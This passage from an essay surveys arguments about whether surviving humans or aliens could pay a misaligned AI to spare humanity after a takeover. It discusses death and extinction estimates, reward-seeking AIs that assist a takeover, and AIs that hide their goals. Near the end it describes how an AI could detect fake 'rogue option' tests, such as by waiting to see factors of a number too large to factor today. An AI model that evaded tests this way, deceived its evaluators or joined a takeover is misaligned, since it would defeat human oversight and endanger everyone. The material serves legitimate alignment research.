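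In most of these cases, a modest charity could cover the premium. Matolcsi didn't expect exactly this division, but thought it might be a decent model. If a few people controlled the universe, or everyone had to follow one agreed plan, payment would depend on those people's values or the values written into the plan. He hoped for a future in which people still disagreed and could act on their own values, and said a future without even a tiny faction willing to pay didn't sound very glorious to him.

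He was also annoyed by people who warn that AI will kill everyone's children but wouldn't spend a billionth of the future's resources to prevent it. This criticism is fair if they would refuse a deal that worked, but not if they doubt that any payment would reach the right AI or change what it did.

### Recreating the dead at home

Soares and Habryka pointed out that the winners could recreate a lost civilization in their own universe instead of paying an AI to spare it. Another commenter proposed that aligned AIs simulate many possible worlds, find people about to be killed by anything at all, and move them from the simulation into the real world.

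Compensating an AI for the delay caused by sparing people might take about 10¹⁴ stars, while recreating them would take one planet for a copy of the Earth, or less for a simulation. Recreation also works whatever the AI's decision theory, because the AI doesn't have to do anything.

Recreating the dead is therefore the better choice for someone who wants more happy lives, although they would have no special reason to prefer it to creating new people. It could also satisfy someone who thinks a sufficiently exact copy of a person is that person. The winners would still have to work out whom to recreate.

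Recreating people doesn't help someone who objects to the killing itself. The people in the losing world still die, and their children don't grow up there. Greenblatt thought that people with ordinary moral views would see no point in running simulations for this purpose, but would find it normal to rescue aliens who would have rescued us.

A comment also suggested asking the AI only to make everyone's death instant and painless, since the winners could then simulate the same people. Anyone satisfied with that would have no reason to trade for the Earth's survival. Matolcsi seems unlikely to be satisfied, since he offered far less for scanned minds than for people left physically alive.

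## 2025 and 2026: Whether an actual AI would take the deal

Even if the winners are sure to keep their side of the deal, a misaligned AI has to want what they offer. A paperclip maximizer that values paperclips anywhere gains from planets in another branch. An AI that cares only about the universe it can see gains nothing from them, whatever decision theory it uses. An AI that wants to keep one particular machine running may want nothing that people in another branch could give it.

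The AI also needs a reason to act on an offer from a world it can't affect. An updateless AI has such a reason, and so does a causal reasoner that suspects it is in a simulation, but a causal reasoner that is sure its world is real does not. The AI also has to work out what the winners would reward, and it has to do so while it is still taking over and building its first factories, because sparing people takes the most resources at that stage.

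### Deciding early

Greenblatt came to think that the timing might not be a serious obstacle. He wrote in replies to comments on the LessWrong copy of his 2025 notes for Redwood Research that he found it plausible that AIs would have the intelligence and computing power for acausal trade before their industrial growth killed anyone. For example, he thought the AIs in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about a race to superintelligence, could have traded before they killed off humanity. He conceded that this is messier if the best way to take over involves killing people.

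One commenter imagined the AI choosing much earlier, before it had built enormous computers. It wouldn't yet know how much anyone would bid for humans, or even whether acausal trade was real. The commenter thought it would scan people's brains, because it could sell the scans to the widest range of buyers and rebuild the solar system later if a buyer wanted that. It would lose only the buyers who insisted on an Earth that had never been interrupted.

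Greenblatt answered that keeping people physically alive would take the AI hardly any longer than scanning them. It could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause to move everyone into them, then resume, probably losing less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact would mean building more in space, which he thought would take less than three extra years and probably less than one. At Ord's rate, the AI would lose about nine galaxies from a three-year delay.

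He also thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that the humans themselves considered almost as bad as death. The commenter wasn't reassured, and suggested that powerful aliens might respect our wishes about as much as we respect those of trees, and that even well-meaning ones might prefer to keep us in a pleasant zoo.

The deal is hardest to make with a weak AI, which would have the strongest reason to kill people and the least ability to predict distant winners. Another commenter argued that an AI only slightly cleverer than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and could remove most of these dangers with an engineered virus once it had enough robots. Greenblatt replied that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI might do better by gaining control gradually. He added that coups are surprisingly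 bloodless, often because that suits their leaders best, and thought the same would apply to AIs. Others objected that an AI, unlike a coup leader, wouldn't need people to rule over.

### A promise by an immature mind

Matolcsi's plan also requires the young AI to bind its future self. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the winners reward the simulated AI only if their own superintelligent AIs confirm it has ensured that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans. A young AI might sincerely try to ensure this and fail, because making a much smarter successor keep a promise is itself an alignment problem.

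Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar difficulty in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a laboratory whose AI could still be shut down, while a reckless competitor is two months from building another that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The laboratory and its AI would both gain from a binding deal, but the laboratory can't tell whether the AI will keep its word, as in Soares's 2022 argument about release. Even the AI may be wrong about what it will do once it is a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the mature AI to an adult who feels no obligation to keep promises made at age four.

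They don't expect a sense of honour to help. They think humans evolved a general dislike of cheating because natural selection couldn't easily produce people who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake. They doubt that AI training would happen to produce the same dislike. Humans also often break their word to people who can no longer retaliate, as European colonists did when they drove Native Americans off land that treaties had guaranteed them.

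Yudkowsky and Soares do think that minds able to understand each other fully could make binding deals. They describe FairBot, a program from research their institute published in 2014. FairBot plays a prisoner's dilemma after reading the other player's code, and cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. A related program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with players that provably cooperate with it, but it takes advantage of some that would cooperate no matter what.

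Humans today can't prove anything comparable about an AI. Winners with an aligned superintelligence might be able to, and the remaining difficulty would be for the young AI to judge the winners. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a used-car buyer illustrates its position. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the dealer wants $8,000. Buying is worthwhile if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. But a dealer who realizes that the buyer can't tell which cars work will bring out the broken ones. A young AI would likewise be trading for something it couldn't inspect, although a large enough offer might make up for its doubts.

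### How many people might die

Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research show how much difference payment could make. He based his figures of 50 percent expected deaths and a 25 percent chance of extinction on three ways a takeover might kill people. He defined extinction as the takeover killing every human in this universe within 300 years, and he counted people as alive if they had agreed to continue as scanned minds. He described the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

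| Cause of death | Estimated deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth after the takeover | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

Trade mainly affects the risk of deaths from industrial growth. Greenblatt thought there was an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared slightly or because somebody would pay it. He first estimated a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, then lowered this to 15 percent because some AIs might have a much stronger motive. Multiplying the 85 percent chance of a motive by the 85 percent chance that it is enough gives a 72 percent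 chance that people are safe from industrial growth. He raised this to about 75 percent because some AIs might not want to grow quickly.

A small incentive would do little about the other two causes. On his figures, even if such incentives prevented every death from industrial growth, the chance of extinction would still be about 9 percent, and about a quarter of people would die in the takeover.

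### Payment and kindness

When a commenter asked how much of his optimism depended on trade, Greenblatt guessed 60 percent, and attributed the other 40 percent to the AI's own kindness. In a later reply, he gave a 35 percent chance that an AI would care enough to devote more than one part in 10 billion of its resources to keeping humans alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would make it worthwhile to devote that much, if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

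That condition makes a large difference. Let a be the chance that it holds, and suppose that trade has no effect otherwise. If kindness and trade are independent, the chance that at least one of them gives the AI a sufficient motive is

1 − 0.65 × (1 − 0.75a).

This is 84 percent if the condition is certain to hold, 59 percent if it has even odds, and 40 percent if it has a one in ten chance. The true figures may be lower, because Greenblatt agreed that the two motives are correlated. If humans, after thinking it over, wouldn't bother to rescue other humans, that would be evidence against both payment and kindness. But aliens that the AI meets in its own universe could pay it even if it didn't care about acausal trade.

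When an AI values resources linearly, paying it to spare humans has an advantage over relying on its kindness. One commenter pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1 percent of it toward apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly prefers a living humanity might still choose the extra galaxy it could reach by letting people die. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources, however much that turned out to be. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for another galaxy.

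The commenter's objection doesn't apply to a trade, because the winners would offer the AI more of what it wants. An AI doesn't have to care about humans at all to give up one galaxy in return for two. Another commenter's calculation doesn't apply to a trade either. It supposed that a person needs about 100 times their own weight in matter to live in minimal comfort. As computing hardware, that matter might do as much in one second as all of today's computers could do in three billion years. The AI would give up a great deal of computing, but the winners could compensate it with equally useful matter.

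Other readers were much more pessimistic about trade. One commenter on the Redwood Research site saw only a 1 percent chance that trade with surviving human branches would make an AI care about us, because, like Soares, the commenter expected those branches to be too rare to offer much. The same person gave kindness another 1 percent and trade with aliens 5 to 10 percent, including trade that the AI only anticipated. The commenter who expected the AI to scan people's brains thought trade was less than 50 percent likely to save us from something like death, and would have said less than 1 percent if not for the chance of being wrong about the whole subject.

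These estimates cover different things. JamesFaville's 30 percent was for survival through insurance of some kind. Greenblatt's 75 percent includes payments from aliens and assumes that the AI is interested in acausal trade, while the first reader's 1 percent covers only payments from human branches. Adding the first reader's figure for aliens still gives only about 6 to 11 percent, so most of the gap with Greenblatt remains. Some of it may come from the conditions attached to Greenblatt's figure. The two also disagree about how likely it is that enough aliens would want humans in particular to survive.

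### AIs that want reward

Training may produce an AI that mainly wants reward, and such an AI might not care about anything offered from far away. If it wants only a high score on its present task, a reward next century is worthless to it. It would then care about future people only if it thought they might be simulating the task, because they would control its score. If it wants reward at any time, anyone who might later restore it from storage could influence it.

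The second kind of AI could be dangerous to humans. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis of AIs that pursue reward and similar goals, raises the speculative possibility that such AIs would help with a takeover because they expected future AIs to reward them for it. Those future AIs would be in the same world, so they could deliver the reward without acausal trade. Suppose an AI thinks misaligned AIs have an 80 percent chance of ending up in control and humans 20 percent, and that both would offer it the same reward with the same reliability. Helping the AIs would then be worth four times as much to it as helping the humans.

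A reward-seeker might also try to collect from both sides. Matolcsi's scheme rewards AIs that take over and then spare people, so an AI could help with the takeover and still hope to please human simulators by leaving people alone. Distant payments might therefore make a reward-seeker's takeover less deadly without making it less likely.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith considered using simulations to find out whether an AI would try to take over at all. Testers could give it what he calls a fake rogue option, an apparent but harmless chance to escape or seize power. But a clever AI may recognize the fake. For example, it could wait to act until it saw the factors of a number too large for anyone today to factor, because it could easily check those factors and testers couldn't supply them.

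Future people with far better technology might produce more convincing fakes. Carlsmith calls this approach especially esoteric and cites Matolcsi's proposal as one version. For it to work, the AI must think it likely enough that people will stay in power and run such tests. It must also have a reason to care what happens if it is being tested, such as a reward for behaving well. An AI doesn't need updateless reasoning to meet these conditions. But if it is confident that humans will lose, it will give little weight to tests by their descendants.

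Carlsmith doesn't think people can rely on fake rogue options in general. He also suggests that ideas about simulations and distant superintelligences could do harm, because they are among the more exotic reasons an AI that behaves well in tests might behave differently once it has real power.

### What tests of today's models could show

Developers can ask a language model whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem or pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging. Its answers would be weak evidence of what a later AI would do after a takeover. A model that has read the arguments can explain why an updateless agent pays, even if the model isn't inclined to pay. The puzzles also guarantee that the predictor is reliable, and an AI considering updateless insurance would not have that guarantee.

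Carlsmith describes a more general problem with testing, which is that people can safely observe an AI only when it has no real opportunity to seize control, and have to infer how it would behave when it had one. If the AI is hiding its goals, it may give whatever answers it expects the testers to like. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even a model's sincere answer may not bind the superintelligence it grows into.

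Carlsmith suggests that testers could more easily measure how well an AI distinguishes real situations from fake ones, since they can use many harmless examples. From the results, they would get some idea of how good a simulation must be to leave an AI of that ability in doubt. They would still have to guess whether the AI could recognize a real chance to take over, because they couldn't safely include one among the examples.
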